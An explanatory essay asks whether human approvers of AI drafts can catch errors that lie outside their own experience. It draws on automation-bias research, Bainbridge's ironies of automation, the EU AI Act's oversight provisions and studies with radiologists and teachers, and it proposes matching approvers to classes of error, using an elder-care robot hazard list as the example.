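# Can human approvers catch AI errors outside their own experience?

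## What an approver does, and how an error gets past

An approver is a person who must agree before an AI system's draft, recommendation or proposed action takes effect. Examples are a caseworker who confirms a fraud finding before a benefits agency acts on it, and a programmer whose coding agent (an AI system that carries out many steps by itself) asks permission before it deletes a file. Lawyers and engineers call this arrangement a "human in the loop". *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines the term as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision. The paper cites over forty government policies in the United States that require human oversight of such decisions, or some human part in them.

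The arrangement assumes that the approver would notice if the output were wrong. That is often a fair assumption, but it is less reliable when noticing the error takes knowledge the approver never needed to learn. Approvers face this problem whenever an AI system's work covers a wider range than their own has.

### A hazard list with a gap

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, uses the example of a company that builds humanoid robots to care for elderly people at home. Before an assessment body will certify such a robot, safety engineers have to list the ways it could injure someone and judge how serious each would be. Suppose a large language model drafts the list in a few minutes and one engineer must sign it. Siddique imagines that the model, trained on general robotics literature, lists mechanical failures and collisions but leaves out how cognitively impaired people behave around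 the robot. A user with dementia may not recognise a warning signal or respond to it, which also changes how serious other hazards on the list are. Siddique rates the same unexpected arm movement as low in severity in a supervised factory cell, high in a rehabilitation clinic and critical in the home of a user with dementia.

The case is invented, but AI models do produce faulty drafts. In one study Siddique collects, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed. In another, between 19 and 37 per cent of the scenarios from four leading models were valid. Current models are much stronger, so these figures show that the problem has existed but are weak evidence of how large it is now.

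The engineer can make two kinds of error. An error of commission is accepting something wrong that the AI put forward, such as an incorrect severity rating in the list. An error of omission is failing to notice something the AI left out, such as the dementia hazard. Omissions are harder to catch because the engineer has to think of the missing hazard unprompted while reading a document that looks finished, whereas a careful reader can at least see a wrong rating and check it.

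The gap is also a silent defect, meaning a flaw in finished work that causes no failed test, warning or visible breakdown. Siddique contrasts safety analysis with software, where compiling and testing give a clear pass or fail. This contrast is somewhat overstated, because software has plenty of silent defects too. Nobody can verify before deployment that a hazard analysis is complete. New kinds of failure emerge through incidents, often years after the design decisions, and companies tend to keep their incident records private for fear of liability. The engineer who signed the list may therefore never learn that it was incomplete, and may sign the next one with more confidence.

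An error is outside an approver's experience if it can be recognised only with knowledge or patterns the approver has never acquired. Whether an error fits this definition therefore depends on who the approver is. A nurse from a dementia ward might notice the gap in the robot's list within a minute, then approve an absurd torque figure for the robot's elbow.

### Why the engineer might miss it

Perhaps the engineer lacks the knowledge to spot the error. Someone who has spent a career on industrial arms, and has never watched a person with dementia deal with an unfamiliar appliance, has no relevant experience to check the list against, so reading it twice will not help. The missing knowledge has to come from choosing a different approver, teaching this one, or providing help during the review.

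An engineer may also know about a problem but defer to the AI. Suppose the engineer had a parent with dementia and wonders whether an alarm might mean nothing to such a user. But the draft is long, fluent and properly formatted, and it seems unlikely that a system trained on so much text would have overlooked something so ordinary, so the engineer drops the thought. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. A course on dementia would not help this engineer. It would make more sense to change when the engineer sees the AI's draft, or how much authority the draft is given.

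The engineer may also have stopped paying attention. This is the fortieth list of the quarter, the previous thirty-nine were fine, and there is a design meeting in ten minutes. In that case, the sensible remedies are a lighter workload, shorter sessions and fewer approvals per person.

From outside, the three failures look the same because each leaves a signature under an incomplete hazard list. A rough way to separate them is to have the engineer review a comparable robot without an AI draft. If the engineer misses the hazard again, they probably didn't know about it. If they find it, their unaided skill (what a person can detect without the AI tool) was adequate, and something about the draft or the conditions of review kept them from catching it the first time. The test can mislead, because people sometimes forget things they know, but it is much better than guessing from the signature.

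Missing knowledge and over-reliance on AI can also occur together. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) report in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that experts over-rely on AI especially in contexts slightly outside their expertise, such as when an experienced software developer uses a coding agent in a new programming language. The developer lacks some knowledge, which makes it more tempting to defer to the agent. General competence may even hide this gap, because much of the output looks familiar. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face one permission request after another stop looking closely at what they approve.

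### Bainbridge's ironies

The worry is much older than language models. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) examined process plants and flight decks where computers had taken over routine control and left people to watch. Bainbridge observed that designers may see operators as unreliable and try to remove them, yet still leave them whatever tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Watching for rare faults is one of those tasks, and people are bad at it. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not watch a source where very little happened for more than about half an hour without losing effective attention. Making operators keep a log does not fix this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

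Bainbridge also made an argument about knowledge, which bears more directly than the one about attention on errors outside the approver's experience. A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. When the computer handles more dimensions than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot follow each decision and can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable overall. If human judgement was inadequate in the first place, the operator has no clear basis for accepting or refusing them. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task". The knowledge needed for monitoring also develops only through use and feedback on whether it worked. Operators who had once run the plant by hand relied on skills that later generations could not be expected to have.

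Not all of this applies to the robot. The chemical plant keeps running while the operator thinks, whereas the engineer can take a week to review the hazard list. The company may also have turned to the AI because it is cheaper and faster, not because engineers were inadequate. So "impossible" is too strong for approval in general. But an approver still needs some standard against which to judge the output, and for errors outside their experience they do not have one, however long they look.

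Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed experiments on two phenomena that researchers had mostly studied separately. Automation complacency occurs when people have several tasks and pay less attention to the automated one because their manual work competes for it. Automation bias occurs when people use imperfect decision aids, and it leads to errors of both omission and commission. The review found both phenomena in novices and experts. It concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals.

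Parasuraman and Manzey argue in their review that deferring and not attending involve overlapping attentional processes, so an engineer who seems to trust the draft too much may partly have looked too little at anything else. Missing knowledge is more clearly a separate problem, because an expert can show automation bias about a subject they understand thoroughly, and a novice can miss an error while paying full attention and not trusting the draft. The studies predate AI systems that write fluent prose, so the conclusion about training is a reason to doubt easy fixes today but doesn't establish what would work.

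### What European law presumes

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the providers of high-risk AI systems and the deployers, the organisations that use them. The European Commission's *Article 14* (consolidated as of 27 July 2026) requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. The Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

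Neither provision binds anyone yet. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, in fields such as education or asylum, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by safety legislation. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duty of AI literacy in Article 4 already applies, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms, but the same reform softened it. Providers and deployers must take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, but they need not guarantee any specific level in any individual.

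The elder-care robot shows how much these rules can leave uncovered. If it counts as machinery, the reform removes it from the direct reach of Articles 14 and 26 and has the Commission write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The recital explaining this change lists the parts of the AI Act that the Commission must carry over, and the list includes Article 14 but not Article 26, which requires competent overseers. In any case, Article 14 concerns people who oversee a high-risk system in use. The language model that drafted the hazard list is an office tool, not a component of the robot, so it is probably not high-risk, and the engineer's signature on its output is probably outside both articles. For a company in the EU, the AI Act obligation that would apply towards that engineer is the softened literacy duty.

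Even where the articles will apply, they do not ensure that overseers can catch errors. The text rightly calls for "necessary competence" but does not explain what that means for a given error, and neither article requires anyone to measure whether overseers catch mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that Article 14 mandates only awareness of automation bias and places this duty on providers, although the bias occurs at the deployer, where workload, motivation and organisation help to cause it. Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions do not prevent the bias, so a duty to keep people aware of it looks inadequate. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect enforcement to be difficult, because to prove that an overseer deferred wrongly, an authority would need to know what the unbiased decision would have been, and for many decisions nobody knows.

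The article has one stronger rule, which covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera. No one may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, and an inspector can check whether this procedure was followed. But lawmakers may waive the rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

### The case for an approver, and the legal critique

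One good reason to require approval despite this record is that people on the spot know things the system does not. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. That assumption is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a physician who knows the patient can correct for it. In the robot's case, the ideal approver would likewise account for the home, the user and the confusion that the draft left out. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later response to Bainbridge, goes further and treats human variability as an asset without which few of the field's usual safety measures would work.

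Approval can also help when the approver is no better than the AI overall, provided the two make different mistakes. An engineer who misses a third of all hazards still adds something if the model misses a different third. This is probably the strongest argument for approval where AI systems already outperform most people, because the approver does not have to be better than the AI. The benefit shrinks if reading the AI's list leads the engineer to think along its lines and miss the same hazards, an effect that Siddique models formally. The engineer also adds nothing when a hazard lies outside the experience of both.

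The remaining reason is that people who suffer harm want someone who can explain the decision and answer for it, which has little to do with catching errors. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible roles for a human in the loop, and correcting errors is only part of one of them. Others include giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the person affected, carrying liability, slowing a process down, and preserving a job. An approver can carry liability without catching any errors, which is convenient for the organisation but hard on the approver.

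In their legal critique, Crootof and colleagues argue that policymakers rarely say which role they want a person to fill, and that without knowing the role, nobody can tell whether adding a person has worked. They use the term "MABA-MABA trap" for the mistake of expecting a person and a machine together to have the strengths of both, when the combination may just as easily join human slowness to machine rigidity. The name comes from lists, made from the 1950s onwards, of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Each list contains some truth, but Bainbridge had already objected in 1983 that such lists ignore how the two work together.

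In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel, and ten sailors died. Its new navigation system let steering control pass between stations, and the notice showing which station had control was so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong one was steering. A rule requiring a human at the helm would not have prevented the collision, because the ship already had helmsmen. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, while nobody responsible for the technology faced any known consequences.

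Crootof and colleagues take no side on whether people should leave the loop, but they recommend that regulators govern the whole system, including its interface, staffing and surrounding organisation. I find nothing in the three reasons for approval that conflicts with this.

The critique still implies that whoever sets up an approval step to correct errors should be able to show that it corrects them.

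### Why accuracy cannot show whether approval works

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs and 50 of them are wrong. An approver reviews them all, catches 10 of the wrong ones and rejects no correct output. The approver decided correctly in 960 cases (950 acceptances and 10 rejections), an accuracy of 96 per cent. But the catch rate, the share of wrong AI outputs that the approver rejects or corrects, is 10 out of 50, or 20 per cent.

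Most of that 96 per cent comes from the AI's own accuracy, because an approver who signed everything unread would score 95 per cent. A more suspicious colleague might catch 40 of the errors but also reject 50 correct outputs. Their false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs wrongly rejected or changed, would be 50 in 950, or about 5 per cent.

| Approver | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs rejected | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
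|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything unread | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Catches a few errors | 10 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 20% | 0% | 96% |
| Suspicious reader | 40 of 50 | 50 of 950 | 80% | 5.3% | 94% |

By accuracy the suspicious reader comes last, below the person who read nothing. The arithmetic behind this is short. If *w* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

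accuracy = 1 − *w*(1 − *c*) − (1 − *w*)*f*.

With *w* at 5 per cent, raising the catch rate by one percentage point adds 0.05 of a point to accuracy, while raising the false-alarm rate by one point subtracts 0.95. Accuracy gives the false-alarm rate nineteen times the weight of the catch rate only because correct outputs are nineteen times as common as wrong ones. Whether that weighting makes sense depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. For the robot, a false alarm might lead to an afternoon spent discussing a hazard that was already under control, and a miss might lead to a user's death.

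A better AI system makes accuracy even less informative. If only 10 outputs in 1,000 are wrong and the approver catches 2, accuracy rises to 99.2 per cent, but the catch rate is still 20 per cent.

The distortion can also make reviewers look worse than they are. Crootof and colleagues describe a Michigan system that accused people of unemployment fraud without human involvement, where an audit found an error rate of 93 per cent. When a human reviewer took part, 44 per cent of the alleged frauds were still erroneous. If the reviewers had faced the same mix of cases and let every true fraud through, they would have had to stop about 94 per cent of the false accusations to bring the error rate down that far. The mix may well have differed, so the 94 per cent should not be taken as a measure of their performance. The error rate after review depends on the error rate before it, so the approver's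 contribution has to be measured separately.

An approver could catch every error by rejecting everything, so catch rate should be considered together with false-alarm rate. Researchers often combine the two in a sensitivity index, d′, which measures how well an approver tells wrong outputs from correct ones.

Even a catch rate can mislead if it lumps all errors together. Suppose that of the 50 wrong outputs, 10 were mechanical slips the engineer had seen many times before, and 40 were mistakes about how people with dementia behave. The 10 errors the engineer caught could all be the mechanical ones. The catch rate would then be 100 per cent for errors within the engineer's experience and zero for errors outside it, and a manager who had tested the engineer only with familiar mistakes would report that the engineer caught every error. In ordinary work the manager would not know there were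 50 errors to find, because the 40 that got through are silent defects, which look just like the 950 correct outputs.

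## Matching approvers to the errors they can recognise

Whoever appoints an approver needs to predict which errors that person could recognise. People's learned ability to recognise errors is closely tied to the cases they have seen, so job titles and years of service, the usual guides, are less reliable than they seem.

### How people come to see that something is wrong

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) found that they mostly agreed about expert intuition, though they had expected to disagree. Klein had spent much of his career studying its successes, and Kahneman had spent much of his demonstrating its failures. Both accept the psychologist Herbert Simon's account of skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back a pattern from memory and the pattern supplies the answer. By one estimate, chess masters hold 50,000 to 100,000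 such patterns.

Neonatal intensive care provides an example outside games. Some nurses could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first they could not say how. Researchers went through particular incidents with them and identified the cues they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature. The researchers then used these cues to create a training programme for new nurses.

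An approver who reads a wrong line in an AI's draft may have the same kind of reaction, sensing that the line is wrong before knowing why, but only if they have already learned the relevant pattern. An omission leaves no cue on the page, so to notice it the approver has to picture the robot in use and include the person the draft left out.

Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for this kind of skill. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A regular environment can still involve chance. Poker players can become skilled even though they lose many hands, because good bets pay off more often than bad ones. Picking individual shares fails the first condition, and so does forecasting political events many years ahead, at which highly educated specialists did no better than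 untrained newspaper readers.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the infection and his predictions came true.

Approving hazard lists only partly meets these conditions. An engineer who estimates how far a robot arm travels after an emergency stop can measure it the same afternoon, but may never find out whether an estimate of how residents will behave around the arm was right. Ten years of signing such lists could therefore produce skill at the first task and little more than confidence at the second, and the engineer's CV would not show the difference.

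### Why seniority may not transfer

Kahneman and Klein argue that professionals are usually skilled at some parts of their job and unskilled at others, which they call "fractionated expertise". Auditors who do well with hard data such as accounts receivable may do much worse with signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will succeed commercially but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced.

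These people kept the same jobs and only switched to a closely related task, but their skill did not transfer. There is even less reason to assume that it will transfer from factory robots to care homes.

Experience from another setting can also mislead. A few of the cues that the neonatal nurses relied on were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse with twenty years on adult wards might have misread them with some confidence. Similarly, if the robot engineer learned the trade in factories where trained workers step back when an alarm sounds, the engineer could reasonably rate a hazard there as low in severity. The same rating would feel well founded but be wrong for a user with dementia, who may not step back.

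The two psychologists differ in emphasis on whether the engineer would notice having reached the limit of their competence. Klein points out that recognising a situation as strange is part of expertise, and that engineers, weather forecasters and logistics specialists typically resist requests to judge matters outside their competence. A structural engineer knows that a chemical engineer, or a structural engineer who works with other materials, may be the right person to ask. Kahneman is more struck by professionals who get good feedback on short-term judgements and carry the resulting confidence over to long-term ones.

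The modesty Klein describes in engineers is encouraging, but those engineers had been asked a question. If a colleague asked the safety engineer whether a resident with dementia would understand the alarm, a good one would probably say to ask a nurse. An engineer reviewing an AI-written hazard list that omits this issue would see only items that look like engineering, and so would have nothing to prompt them to consult a nurse.

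Both psychologists agree that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is correct. A correct intuition feels the same as a faulty one, and confidence often depends on how coherent the available information is, whatever its quality. A fluent draft is very coherent, so asking prospective approvers how sure they would feel is not much use. It is more informative to ask which cases of this kind they have handled and whether they found out how those cases ended.

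This account covers quick recognition, but approvers can also check work slowly. An engineer can read up on dementia, redo a calculation or telephone a care home. However, people seldom look something up unless they suspect a gap, and that suspicion usually comes from recognition.

### Experienced readers and wrong suggestions

Experience helps people resist wrong advice within their own field. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw each image alongside a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, but twelve of the next forty were wrong.

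| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The accuracy gap between the beginners and the most experienced readers was less than three points when the AI's suggestions were right and almost 26 points when they were wrong. A hospital that compared its radiologists on ordinary days, when the AI was mostly right, would therefore see little benefit from experience. The middle group did only five points better than the beginners when the suggestions were wrong, so whatever protected the most experienced readers took a long time to build up. Even the most experienced readers were wrong on more than half of those images.

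These figures do not separate errors caused by ignorance from errors caused by deference to the AI. The researchers acknowledged, according to the trade outlet Diagnostic Imaging, that they had not compared the results with those of radiologists reading without AI. The twelve images may have been hard ones that beginners would often have misjudged alone. The true catch rates were also at least as high as the figures in the third column, because a radiologist who rejected the AI's category but chose another wrong one had caught the error and still counted as incorrect.

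Another mammography experiment had a similar result. Readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI had missed the cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) cautions that the evidence of harm from wrong AI advice comes from smaller or non-randomised studies. The evidence fairly consistently shows harm, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

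An experiment with teachers comes closer to isolating deference. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's five-part exercise, a list of which answers were right, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, where a fair grade was 8 and the proposal was harsh, while the others saw one with a single right answer, where a fair grade was 2 and the proposal was lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed grade to a colleague or an AI system, then measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the fair one.

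When the proposal was harsh, teachers ended up 1.39 points away from it on average if they believed it came from a colleague, and 1.59 points away if they believed it came from an AI. This difference of 0.20 points is about 14 per cent of the colleague figure. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22 per cent. When the proposal was lenient, the label made no significant difference.

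These teachers had the knowledge they needed, because the list told them which answers were correct. The size of the AI effect did not vary significantly with teaching experience, which averaged about twenty years. The effect looked larger among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but some of the estimates overlap too much for firm comparisons.

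The label also explains only a small part of the error. The harsh grade was three points too low, and under either label the teachers' own grades were still about a point and a half from the fair one on average. They corrected about half of the error, even though the answer was printed in front of them. Some may have had their own views on what four right answers out of five deserve, but seeing a grade on the page still seems to have influenced them more than being told where it came from.

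### Knowing about AI is a different kind of experience

Organisations often respond to this problem by teaching approvers about AI, and the softened literacy duty in the EU's AI Act also encourages this. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, give some reason for caution about this approach. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from partly hidden images, with seven or ten seconds for each. Most participants then received advice described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answers.

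People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20 per cent chance of switching after AI advice. The chance was 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate what they know. A survey of different people at one moment cannot establish that background causes these differences, but if it does, a short introductory course might make staff more deferential than no course at all.

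The curve shows how often people deferred to the AI, not how often they caught its errors. Horowitz and Kahn counted every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so someone who ignored all advice would get a perfect score of zero despite rejecting every useful correction. Their measure of AI background is based mainly on familiarity and use. Factual knowledge made up only a fifth of it, partly because the quiz was so hard that only 25 of about 9,000 people answered both questions correctly.

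Skill at the task also had an effect. Participants first did five practice rounds, and each additional correct answer was associated with a drop of about one percentage point in switching after AI advice. The difference between none correct and all five is five or six points, close to the size of the rise and fall in the AI-background curve. Horowitz and Kahn treat practice accuracy as a measure of self-confidence, so the drop may reflect greater confidence as well as greater skill.

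Horowitz and Kahn argued that members of the public could stand in for military personnel on a task as simple as identifying aircraft, but a follow-up casts some doubt on that. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same exercise to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and trusted the algorithm more appropriately. Kahn and colleagues think that military education and exposure to AI contributed, but say they cannot prove it. Cadets differ from other young adults in many ways besides their courses, and fewer than half of those invited took part.

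For the elder-care robot, a course on AI might teach the engineer when language models tend to go wrong, but it would not teach them how a frightened person with dementia behaves when a machine reaches for their arm.

### Better results from experts at their own work

Some evidence suggests that experts are less prone to automation bias on tasks close to their own work. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, examined why studies disagree about this bias. Nine studies found it and four did not. Five of the nine recruited workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing site to judge matters in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two gave people with relevant training tasks that were not part of their work; for example, medical students labelled articles by topic. The bias was much weaker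 when experts did tasks similar to their jobs, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind.

Nine studies is a small number, and the three groups into which the survey sorts them add up to ten. Ziadeh and Knoche prefer the explanation that people are more motivated to take care over work that matters to them. This fits the teacher experiment reasonably well, since grading is part of the teachers' job but no actual student would receive the grade. However, the same pattern would appear if experts at their own work simply knew more about the cases. Either explanation is a reason to choose approvers who do this work every day and will be affected by the result.

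*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) compared how 140 radiologists judged chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, across 324 patients and 15 kinds of abnormality. The radiologists gave probabilities from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured how far these fell from a reference answer. AI help made some radiologists more accurate and others less accurate. Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who would benefit, either separately or together. Radiologists' accuracy without AI also did not predict how much the AI would change it.

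This is compatible with the mammogram study because the two measured different things. Dratsch and colleagues analysed right and wrong AI suggestions separately, and experience helped almost only when the suggestion was wrong. Yu and colleagues looked at how experience related to the average effect of AI across all cases, and in most of those the AI was nearly correct. Its prediction was off by less than 20 points in about 176,000 judgements and by more than 80 points in 371. Even a large advantage from experience in those 371 would barely change the average.

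Across the whole group in the same data, radiologists' own estimates were about 17 points worse with the AI than without it when the AI was off by more than 80 points. When the AI was off by less than 20, their estimates improved by less than one point. Radiologists who were better without AI tended to remain better with it, so skill still mattered for the final answer even though it did not predict how much their performance changed with AI.

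*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), a related paper by several of the same researchers, found that radiologists on average gave AI predictions too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias. Both results can hold, because a person may undervalue good AI advice most of the time and still follow the AI when it is badly wrong. A blanket instruction to trust the AI less could therefore lead approvers to reject good advice without catching many more errors.

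In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four radiologists to sort deposits in the neck arteries into six types from written scan reports, without the images. The two juniors had four to five years of experience and the two seniors had seven to nine. Unaided, the juniors agreed with an expert consensus on 61.75 per cent of arteries and the seniors on 77 per cent. With help from DeepSeek-R1, the stronger of two AI models, the juniors reached 87.75 per cent and the seniors 92.25 per cent.

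So the AI closed most of the gap between juniors and seniors, and both groups improved a great deal. DeepSeek-R1 working alone scored 87.41 per cent on the full set of patients from which the readers' cases came. With its help, the juniors scored about the same as the model alone, and the seniors scored about five points higher. This comparison is rough because the sets of cases are not identical, but it suggests that the juniors' review added little to what the model had already done.

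Wang and colleagues also found that 33 of the juniors' 800 readings were right without AI but wrong with it, mostly in borderline cases. The overall scores imply that roughly 240 readings changed from wrong to right with DeepSeek-R1, so accuracy improved overall. But each group had only two readers, and every reader did the unaided round first, so practice may explain part of the gain.

Seniority also looks like an unreliable predictor of performance in a 2026 meta-analysis of AI-assisted fracture diagnosis, *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*. On its own, seniority made no significant difference between studies, but once the researchers adjusted for the type of scan, junior clinicians working with AI did worse than senior ones.

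### When people judge work outside their field

Almost all of these experiments vary how long people have practised or how well they know AI. Few studies test what happens when a competent person reviews work from a neighbouring field, which is what an organisation needs to know when choosing an approver for the robot's hazard list.

*GPQA* (Rein et al., 2023), a test built for another purpose, shows a stark gap between specialists and non-specialists on very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who held or were studying for doctorates in the question's field answered 65 per cent correctly. Highly skilled people from other fields answered 34 per cent correctly, although they could search the web freely and spent over half an hour on each question on average. Guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent.

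These participants were capable and had time and a search engine, but they still lost most of the score because they lacked the background. The gap would probably be smaller in everyday work, because the questions were designed so that outsiders would fail even with web access. The participants also had to answer the questions themselves, while an approver judges a proposed answer. That can be easier than producing one, or harder if the proposed answer is wrong but persuasive.

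The 2023 trial *Deep learning based automatic detection algorithm for acute intracranial haemorrhage* tested software for detecting bleeding in the brain. Doctors from outside radiology classified 91.9 per cent of patients correctly without the software and 95.1 per cent with it. With the software, accuracy rose from 94.6 to 97.4 per cent for radiologists and from 97.6 to 98.7 per cent for neuroradiologists, who specialise in images of the brain and nervous system. The doctors from outside radiology improved most but remained the least accurate. These figures combine cases where the software was right with cases where it was wrong, so they do not show which doctors caught its mistakes.

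Other studies bear on the question but don't settle it. Yu and colleagues found no difference in how AI affected chest specialists and other radiologists, but reading chest X-rays may be too ordinary a task for radiologists to count as leaving their field. None of the four radiologists in the carotid study had specialised training in the blood vessels of the head and neck, so the seniors' advantage came from general experience, and there was no specialist to compare them with. Mitchell and colleagues' warning about experts slightly outside their expertise fits this situation exactly, but none of these studies measured how much the catch rate falls, which an approver's employer would want to know.

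Nobody has yet given robot engineers and dementia nurses with equal years of service the same AI-written hazard lists, some with errors about mechanics and some with errors about dementia. If field match matters as much as Kahneman and Klein's account implies, each group in such an experiment should catch the errors in its own field and miss those in the other, and years of service should help only within a group. For now, the case for matching approvers to errors rests on a well-supported theory of skill, the GPQA result and some suggestive medical comparisons. I would still match them, because the alternative is to assume that skill transfers between fields, and there is less evidence for that.

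### A table of errors and approvers

To match approvers to errors, an organisation first lists the classes of error that could do serious harm and what someone would have to know to recognise each one. It then names an approver with that knowledge for each class, or leaves the entry blank if it has nobody.

If the safety engineer writes the list of classes alone, the dementia hazard will be missing from the table for the same reason that it went unnoticed in the draft. Kahneman and Klein recommend a premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed disastrously and everyone takes two minutes to write down why. A facilitator then collects reasons from each person in turn, starting with the leader. People produce more criticisms when they take the failure as certain, and they voice doubts that a committed team would otherwise suppress. For the robot, who attends matters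 more than the technique. Six engineers will imagine the kinds of failure that engineers think of, so the company should also invite a care worker, a nurse and a relative of someone with dementia.

The next step is to ask, for each class of error, where a person could have learned to recognise it and found out whether they were right. This is stricter than asking who is qualified, because it rules out a senior manager who has supervised care projects for years without watching a resident use anything. The rows below show what the result might look like for the elder-care robot, though a real company would need more of them.

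| Class of error in the hazard list | Knowledge needed to recognise it | Who learns this with feedback | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure for force, speed or stopping distance | How similar arms behave under test | Robot engineers, who measure the result | Safety engineer |
| Missing hazard when the robot steadies or lifts a frail person | How frail people grip, lean and fall | Physiotherapists and care nurses | Physiotherapist |
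| Warning that a user with dementia will not understand | How people with dementia respond to alarms and unfamiliar devices | Dementia nurses and experienced home carers | Dementia nurse |
| Severity rating that suits a factory but not a home | How the arm moves, and who is likely to be near it | No single occupation | Safety engineer and dementia nurse together |
| Missing hazard from the home itself, such as a loose rug, a pet or a visiting child | What ordinary homes are like over many visits | Home carers and occupational therapists | Nobody yet |
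| Harm that builds up over months, such as lost strength because the robot does the fetching | What happens to people who live with such a robot for a long time | Hardly anyone so far | Nobody |

The fourth row needs two people because the severity depends on two facts. An engineer can see that the arm may move unexpectedly, and a nurse can see that the user will not step back. If they review the list separately, each may assume the other is responsible for the rating, so they should settle those ratings together.

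The company can fill the blank in the fifth row by paying an occupational therapist for a few days. It can't fill the blank in the sixth by appointing anyone, because the feedback that would train such an approver does not exist yet. Approval from someone more eminent would make people more confident without adding any knowledge. The company could instead start with a small number of homes, follow the residents for a year, and tell the assessment body that nobody has been able to judge this class of harm.

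Several approvers cost more than one, and a small company will not find a specialist for every row. It can start with the rows where a missed error could kill someone, and let one person cover several rows if they have worked on real cases in each. Moderate experience may not be enough. In the mammogram study, moderately experienced readers did little better than beginners when the AI was wrong, so a week's placement in a care home should not qualify the engineer to approve the third row.

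The last column of the table lists who could recognise each error, but those people may still miss it. The most experienced radiologists had the right knowledge for their task and still gave the wrong rating on more than half of the images with wrong suggestions. Whether approvers catch an error depends partly on how and when they see the AI's draft.

The table does change what a signature means. The AI Act calls for overseers with the "necessary competence", and each row of the table lists an error and the competence needed to recognise it. The physiotherapist would sign only for hazards of lifting and steadying. The assessment body would receive the blank rows as well as the signed ones, so that nobody there mistakes the engineer's signature for a judgement about dementia.

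## A model of what is lost when the AI's draft is read first

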